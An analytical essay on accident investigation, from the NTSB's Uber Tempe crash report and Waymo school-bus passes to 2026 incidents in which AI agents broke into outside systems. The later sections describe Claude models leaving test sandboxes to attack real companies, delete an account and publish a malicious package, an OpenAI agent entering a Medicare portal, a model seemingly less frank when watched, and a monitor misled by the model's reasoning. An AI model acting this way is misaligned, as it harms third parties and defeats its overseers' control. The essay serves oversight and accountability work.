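Accident investigators try to establish what a machine did and why. The behaviour has already occurred in ordinary use, so they do not have to ask whether the machine behaves differently under test. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. It hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and she died at the scene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for twenty months, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash largely from the car's own logs.

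### The Board and the companies it investigates

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that determines the probable causes of transport accidents, recommends changes and evaluates how well other government agencies protect safety. Federal law lets it examine wreckage and subpoena witnesses and records, but it cannot write rules for cars or fine anyone.

Like other accident investigators, the National Transportation Safety Board does not assign blame or liability, and nobody may use its report on an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Arizona prosecutors handled criminal liability separately, and the car's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

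The Board also includes organisations with relevant knowledge in the inquiry as "parties". In Tempe these were Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which sets out the facts about the driving system, lists a working group of three: an NTSB investigator as chair, the chief of staff of Uber's group and a senior adviser at Volvo. Two of the three worked for companies with a stake in the result. To limit the risk of bias, the Board lets parties help gather facts but has its own staff do the analysis and its members vote on the cause. In this case the members named two of the parties, Uber's group and the Arizona department, as contributors to the crash.

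### The last six seconds

The car carried radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When these sensors detected an object, the software classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally continues along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as standing still.

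| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Radar makes the first detection; no path predicted |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths |
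| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |
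| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | The operator brakes |

The sensors detected the pedestrian when the car was still about 350 feet away. The software failed to use that warning because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. If two readings a second apart place an object 10 feet and then 15 feet from the kerb, software that keeps both can project that the object will be at 20 feet a second later. Without the first reading, it cannot calculate which way the object is moving. Uber's designers also had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators regularly encountered such people on their routes.

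The braking rules made matters worse. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g (71 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity), or braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The operator got no alert during that second. The car then braked up to its limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed only gradually.

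A rough calculation suggests that the one-second delay mattered less than Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking force could build up. The car was about 73 feet from the pedestrian when the delay began, based on its logged speeds. If it had started to brake then, within those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. If it had braked as hard as the road surface allowed, about 0.92 g, it would have needed about 68 feet to stop and might just have avoided her.

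Better prediction would have helped much more. Uber later ran its September 2018 software through a simulation of the crash. The software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and braked in time.

### The operator's account and the records

The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse. She said that moments before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which was part of her job. The tablet's log contained no input from her for the last 19 minutes. Video from inside the car showed her placing a phone low on the centre console before the drive. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that a television programme had played on her account throughout the trip.

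NTSB staff used the video to time the operator's glances. She looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her last long glance down ran from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact, so it covered nearly the whole period in which the software was reclassifying the pedestrian.

Investigators also examined whether anyone could have seen the pedestrian in time. In the video from the car's front camera, she becomes visible only two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it much brighter than it looks in the video. When police drove the same car slowly towards an officer with a bicycle, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet. That distance is probably generous, because the driver knew what to look for. The NTSB relied more on the shape of the road, and concluded that an attentive operator would have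 had two to four seconds to start reacting.

### How the Board weighed the causes

The Board found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It said that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against inattention, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed two other contributing factors, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

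That statement covers the braking design only indirectly, through its criticism of Uber's risk assessment, since the Board separately found that the design had made testing on public roads more dangerous. The Board found the same of Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's own collision-avoidance system, whose radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supplied better evidence by testing a real car with a moving dummy. The car either stopped in time or slowed down a great deal.

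Uber's controls, like the income checks in the housing benefit example, existed but did not operate reliably. The company banned phones and had cameras inside its cars, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings and could not document how often they did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Yet in autumn 2017 it reduced the crew from two people to one. An auditor could have found this weakness before the crash by drawing a random sample of shifts and asking for evidence that someone had reviewed the video.

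Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car, so Uber had not submitted one. In its guidance, the federal government asked developers for a safety self-assessment but did not require one. By late 2019 only 16 companies had filed a self-assessment, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

It is debatable whether the Board should have listed the operator's lapse first among the causes. The Board cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as failures become rarer, and the operator had completed the route 73 times. A lapse is foreseeable when a company relies on one person to do something that people are known to do badly, so it seems odd to put the lapse first. The Board could reply that streaming a television programme is more than a lapse of attention, and that an attentive operator would probably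 have avoided or softened the impact. Investigators can establish from the logs when the operator looked up, but they have to use judgement to rank her failure against Uber's.

The recommendations all concern organisations. The Board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to make self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require an application that includes a plan for managing inattentive operators. It could not force either to comply. The Board asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days (NTSB, 2019), and NHTSA replied the following March (NHTSA, 2020).

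Uber made changes before it resumed testing in December 2018, without waiting for the final report. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's system switched on and put two people in each car. It acted partly on its own reviews, and investigators had also told it about safety problems as they found them. Arizona had made no changes by the time the report came out.

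### What made the reconstruction possible

Uber had recorded what the sensors detected, how the software classified it and what the car planned to do, and it gave investigators the data for the whole trip. The sensors had worked, but the software had misused their data. Without the record of classifications, investigators would have known only that the car failed to brake, and they might have blamed a faulty sensor.

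The software also stayed the same long enough for investigators to study it. The car and the rest of Uber's fleet of that model ran version 2018.071.3p1, so investigators knew which program had been driving. If Uber had updated the fleet overnight without keeping the old version, an explanation based on the new one might have been wrong.

Investigators could not easily have read the logs without Uber's help. At their request, the company produced a playback of the sensor data, which they used to build the timeline. This is the weakest point in the evidence, because the company under investigation both held the record and interpreted it. The NTSB compared Uber's figures on the car's movements with those from Volvo's separate recorders and found them consistent. However, Volvo's recorders did not record how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian, so that part of the timeline depends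 on Uber's data.

The playback showed what the software did that night, whereas Uber and Volvo used simulations to estimate what other software would have done. The simulation results depend on assumptions about the sensors and the pedestrian's movements.

Finally, nobody could dispute that the crash had happened, so the investigators could spend their time on the cause. There was a body, a damaged car with tyre marks from the bicycle on its bumper, and an emergency call within about two minutes.

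### Waymo vehicles and school buses

The Board is now examining a pattern of incidents that did not involve a crash. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In October 2025 NHTSA began an evaluation of Waymo's robotaxis. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* cites a single media report from Atlanta as the trigger. More cases soon emerged in Texas, where officials counted at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and December, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

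Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update that it said it had already completed in November, but the school bus passes continued. In January the NTSB opened its own inquiry, with Waymo and the Austin school district as parties. By then the district had counted about two dozen incidents, none involving a collision. Waymo's chief safety officer was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

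The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one case in detail. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

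School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes further than the Board, which has not yet determined a cause. It is established that the assistant gave the car a wrong answer. As in Tempe, the last person involved is the easiest to name, but the Board would still have to explain why the car requested help after stopping correctly, what the assistant could see, and why the car acted on the answer while the stop arms were out.

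The incidents may not all have the same cause. A software update might correct how a car interprets a bus's signals without preventing a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. Investigators therefore have to reconstruct each case separately and know which software version the car was running. Their evidence is better than in Tempe in one respect, because the buses carry their own cameras and the school district is independent of Waymo.

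According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, the Board added another pass, on 25 March, to its inquiry. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in early 2027 at the soonest.

NHTSA has opened a second review, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the recall fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

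"Most" is hard to interpret without the number of incidents and the period they cover. Suppose there were 12 passes in the three school months before the update and 18 in the six after it. Then 60 per cent came after the update, yet the monthly rate fell from four to three. If the fleet had also grown, the rate per car would have fallen further. The recall would still have failed, though, because Waymo was supposed to have removed the defect.

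### Should AI have a similar board?

Several people have proposed an investigator of this kind for AI in general. In September 2026, experts called for a new federal investigative agency after AI agents broke out of test environments, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that a bipartisan bill in Congress would create a review board for both cyber and AI incidents.

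GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes the most detailed case for independent investigations. It discusses how OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. Voluntary investigations produced useful lessons but left important questions open.

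An independent board can examine the regulator as well as the company and publish its findings for competitors to use. Reviews run by AI developers can still be valuable, as Uber's own were, but Uber could not investigate Arizona or NHTSA, and other developers would have learned only what Uber chose to tell them.

The main objection is that many AI harms leave no visible crash scene like the one in Tempe. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot may never find out why. The Dutch probation service used a faulty reoffending score for seven years without noticing, and the US veterans' health service had no error reports that mentioned AI. A board that waits for an accident would not have heard of any of these cases.

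In reply, Kara's brief recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its source. The school-bus inquiry supports part of this proposal, because the NTSB is investigating a series of events in which nobody was hurt.

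The reply works well for separate events such as break-ins, which have a time, a target and usually a log, but it is much weaker for harm spread thinly over thousands of people. A developer cannot report a near miss it has not noticed, and investigating a single wrong answer would show little about how often a chatbot gives one. Auditors who sample results, as in the tests of election chatbots, are better able to find that kind of harm. A board could then investigate how the fault arose and why nobody caught it.

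Incident reporting is expanding in the United States. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a White House demand in October that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Officials were still designing the disclosure process, and the federal practices published that month on preparing for incidents are voluntary. Hoefer argues that a shared factual record would make AI harms easier to deal with. A developer's disclosure is only a start on such a record, since investigators in Tempe also needed the phone records and Volvo's data to check what people told them.

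Developers may be reluctant to report candidly if a report can be used against them. Kara therefore suggests trying "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to those who report early. But these could let a company escape responsibility by confessing first. The NTSB's rules offer a narrower model. They keep the Board's report out of civil suits for damages, but they did not stop prosecutors from charging the operator in Tempe.

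Another dispute concerns political control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. An investigative board would have no rules to enforce, so a president who controlled it would have less power over companies than one who controlled a regulator. Political control could still ruin the board's findings. The NTSB told NHTSA, another federal agency, that its approach to automated cars was inadequate. A board that needed White House approval for its reports might never publish such a criticism.

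A board would also have to choose which cases to investigate. If developers reported 2,000 near misses a year and the board could investigate 20, picking only the most serious would teach it little about ordinary failures. It could take the 15 most serious and draw the other five at random, which is roughly how California's safety inspectors choose some workplaces.

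## Reviewing incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing or training entered the systems of several outside organisations. No body like the NTSB was responsible for investigating, so most of what the public knows comes from the developers' own reviews. These reviews resemble the Army's after-action reviews more than crash inquiries, and the Army's four questions are a reasonable way to judge them: what was supposed to happen, what did happen, what went wrong, and what should change.

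On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases and eventually found four.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises involved here. Anthropic said in its September assessment that Claude's prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope.

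| Model | What it did in real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Got into a third party's system and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in one run it also deleted a user's account | In the run studied most closely, the system stopped responding |
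| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and lacked the cyber safeguards of the public products. The earliest was in January 2026, and nobody at either company noticed any of them at the time.

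Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its first review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. It identified three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Its first search, of 141,006 runs, had missed a batch of transcripts from tests with internet access.

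### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The models arguably had good reason to think that whatever they reached was simulated. The company was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three, an internal research model, had stopped on its own.

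By September it had abandoned the first conclusion and had good reason to doubt the second. It conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

Anthropic also reran the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, for up to ten further actions. The model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of these reruns, so the original stop may have been luck. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 68 per cent chance of stopping within 200 actions. But if whatever made it continue through one set of ten actions also made it continue through the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

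The two faults in the new diagnosis are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

### Arguing cause from repeated runs

A language model may act differently each time it is rerun from the same point, so a reviewer has to rerun it many times, with and without a change to one condition, and compare how often the behaviour occurs. By contrast, the Dutch inspectorate got the same number every time it recomputed a reoffending score, and investigators in Tempe could play back the car's log.

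Anthropic did this with the transcript in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company.

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model engaged with the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added a domain record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Added a message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

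Suppose a reviewer had made only one unchanged rerun and one with the notice, and the model had gone ahead in the first and stopped in the second. If the notice had no effect and the model went ahead 69 per cent of the time either way, this result would still occur in 21 per cent of such comparisons (0.69 × 0.31).

The published percentages are what 48 reruns of each version would give, with 33 going ahead in the unchanged version and 11 with the notice. That is a difference of 46 percentage points. Its standard error is

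√(0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 48 + 0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 48) ≈ 0.09

so the 95 per cent range is about 28 to 64 points, and chance is a very poor explanation. For the domain record, the difference is 2 points and the range runs from a 17-point increase to a 21-point reduction. The record may well have had a moderate effect that 48 reruns were too few to detect. Both ranges would also be wider if many reruns started from the same few points, because those results are not fully independent.

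Editing a model's reasoning can itself affect the outcome. When Anthropic inserted a neutral sentence into the research model's reasoning, the stopping rate rose from 5.5 to 14 per cent. When it inserted a sentence stating that the environment was real, the rate was 100 per cent. The fair baseline for measuring the effect of that statement is therefore 14 per cent.

Reruns have other weaknesses. They begin partway through a run, after the model has taken some questionable actions, and another Claude model invents the replies from the outside world. A language model also grades most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a badly calibrated grader will usually make similar errors in both conditions.

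### Misconfiguration, misunderstanding or misaligned aim

The misconfiguration was one cause, because the models could not have harmed outsiders from a sealed network. It was not the only one, since other models behaved differently in the same position. Anthropic placed nine models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of reruns, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back every time.

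A model that has only misunderstood its instructions should stop when it learns that a target is real or off limits. Opus 4.7 mostly fits that description. When asked, it usually said that the company was real and that it was authorised to access the system. Telling it that it lacked permission sharply reduced the attacks. It was still negligent, because in the reruns it raised permission as an issue only 1.5 per cent of the time.

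Mythos 5's actions are harder to excuse. At one point in its run, adding technical signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which its output mentioned that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns whether or not those signs were added. It gave up its original plan only when Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of reruns.

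There is much weaker evidence that the models had aims of their own, such as breaking into companies. A model with such an aim would likely continue after learning the truth, or look for targets unrelated to its task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. In tests where the research model was offered a way to end the task without penalty just after the intended target went offline, it accepted within four turns every time. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. Both results suggest that the models were under pressure to finish a task that had become impossible.

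One of Anthropic's arguments for biased reasoning is less convincing than it looks. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence on its own judged 79 per cent of it to be from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so in only 1 per cent of its actions during the incident. However, the copies were asked about the evidence directly and did not see the rest of the run, including the prompt that ruled out internet access. A sensible person who had read that prompt would also have been slower to conclude that the internet was real. Showing the copies the prompt but none of the earlier actions would be a better test.

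### The finding of no concealment

Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions in these four incidents. The transcripts record every command the models issued, so this finding is stronger than one based on the models' own accounts of what they did. The affected organisations could test it further by comparing the transcripts with their own logs.

The models may not have been frank. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27 per cent when told that the answer was a private note its operators would not read. In 19 per cent of the actions where it called its surroundings simulated, a tool for interpreting its internal activity found signs that it represented them as real. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive because such tools can produce false explanations.

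The finding also leaves out a separate incident that AISI reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that case too, but the testers had deliberately given it access.

### Which findings can an outsider check?

| Finding | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The malicious package was public for less than an hour | The software repository's records | The repository's operators |
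| Mythos 5 explained away signs that the internet was real | A transcript that Anthropic has published | Anyone |
| What the other models did | Unpublished transcripts and the affected organisations' logs | METR, and partly those organisations |
| How behaviour changed in reruns | The exact model versions and the edited transcripts | METR, if Anthropic gives it each version |
| There were no other cases as serious | About 481 million transcripts | METR, by testing the search |
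| Changes in training probably made Mythos 5 worse | Training records | Anthropic, unless it opens them to METR |

The first finding shows why outside records are useful. Anthropic said in September that the package had been available for about 90 minutes, then corrected the statement the next day.

The claim about other cases is the hardest to check. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. But with only four known incidents to test it on, the search's true detection rate could be as low as 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. METR could plant invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

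The review should also repeat the search with the models' reasoning removed. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, because the reasoning referred to a simulation and the monitor concluded that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic added monitors that halt a run when a model probes the boundary of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also made those environments more secure and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include an exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic had never tested that situation in a cyber exercise where some signs pointed to a simulation and others to a real system.

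These measures address the misconfiguration more directly than the behaviour, whose origin remains partly unclear. The most revealing evidence comes from the training history, which no outsider could have learned from the transcripts. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, and the company released that version. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

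In a simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often they would do the same on a real network.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its own results cast some doubt on this, because Mythos 5 also tried to cross the boundaries of its environment in about 60 per cent of simulated coding tasks it could not otherwise complete. An OpenAI agent had already entered a government system in June while working on an ordinary research question.

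### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme, run by Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case largely from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

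| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been informed | 92 |

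OpenAI detected the breach in a review of billions of past test and training runs. The company told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. It sent this message to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it in a daily check almost 36 hours later.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been affected. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to government websites and for how it had responded. It also described when it became aware, what happened and what it is changing.

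The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the official review, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The review also criticised the government's procedures, which worked for malicious hacking but were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they were slow to consider its implications beyond the technical repair.

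The review was useful but not independent. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists Services Australia among the participating agencies, so the agency that had missed the email for a day and a half helped review how the email was handled. The review also focused mainly on the government's preparedness rather than on why the agent had acted as it did.

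Parliament offered a more independent check. A joint select committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its initial responses "fell short". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Australian committees can normally summon witnesses and documents, but they have little practical power over people and records abroad. The tabled emails therefore show much more about delays in Canberra than about the 29 days or more between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

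They also do not explain the agent's behaviour. It had a research task, so it is much harder to argue that it mistook the portal for a target in a hacking exercise. A reviewer could rerun the task with an added instruction to use only published data. An unclear instruction would be a likely cause if the break-ins stopped, but the agent's disregard for limits would be a better explanation if they continued.

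### How complete is the public record?

The Medicare breach is one of 19 cases of its agents misbehaving that OpenAI had published by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The number depends on what the company looked for, found and chose to publish, so it cannot be used to compare OpenAI with a developer that searched less thoroughly.

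OpenAI initially chose not to disclose at least one incident. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI's monitoring may also have been slow. In iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until well after the threat had been contained.

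An investigator with legal powers could ask for the cases a company left out. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. However, the EU AI Act's exemption for research and testing may put some of these incidents outside the Commission's authority.

### Self-review and independent review

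A developer has advantages in reviewing its own agents because it holds the logs and the exact model versions, and its staff know how they trained each model. Anthropic identified three incidents a day after it started looking. Within six weeks it also replaced a favourable diagnosis with a harsher one, which is some evidence of good faith.

The July account was public for almost six weeks, and readers could not rerun the models to discover that the reassuring stop was rare. A company can also choose which edits to test and which to report. If it tries 20 edits that have no effect, on average one will look statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. An independent reviewer should therefore choose the edits, the starting points and the number of reruns before testing begins.

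Anthropic's agreement with METR partly achieves this. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. METR's access depends on this contract, unlike the NTSB's, which is set by law. The NTSB's rule of excluding companies from the analysis would also suit reruns, for which the developer has to supply the model.

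The developer must also preserve the evidence, because an outsider can repeat an experiment only with the same model version, its instructions and enough of the environment to rebuild it. Tamper-evident logs would help prove what the agent did, but they are not enough to repeat the experiment if the model has been deleted.

### Candour, liability and deadlines

In July, Anthropic described its approach as a "blameless postmortem", a review that, like the NTSB's, does not assign blame. But the organisations the models broke into may want compensation, and the admission about Mythos 5's training would help their lawyers. A cautious legal department might have removed that admission, and other developers would have lost perhaps the most useful lesson in the assessment.

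Blamelessness can also go too far. One expert quoted by Scimex (2026) warned that "the AI went rogue" must not become a way to shift responsibility away from institutions. Bot Mutiny reports that the Australian government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The offence would give developers a strong reason to secure their tests, but it would also discourage them from searching old logs for incidents nobody else has noticed.

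A reasonable compromise is to keep a developer's analysis of causes out of civil suits, as US law does for the NTSB's reports, while leaving the logs and other facts available to courts. The protection could apply only if the developer gave prompt notice of the incident, so that it could not wait months and then publish a candid review to limit its liability.

Australia has not yet settled what prompt notification means. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but these create no new duty and commit it only to considering mandatory reporting with a time limit, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The national auditor had already recommended a narrower duty in December 2025. It would cover breaches at other organisations that involve Medicare or welfare reference numbers, according to iTnews' *Services Australia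 may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. If OpenAI is right that its agent accessed no personal information, that duty would probably not have applied.

When a time limit starts matters as much as how long it is. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of documenting the breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. Shortening that wait would also require a duty to check the logs of agents that might have internet access soon after each run.
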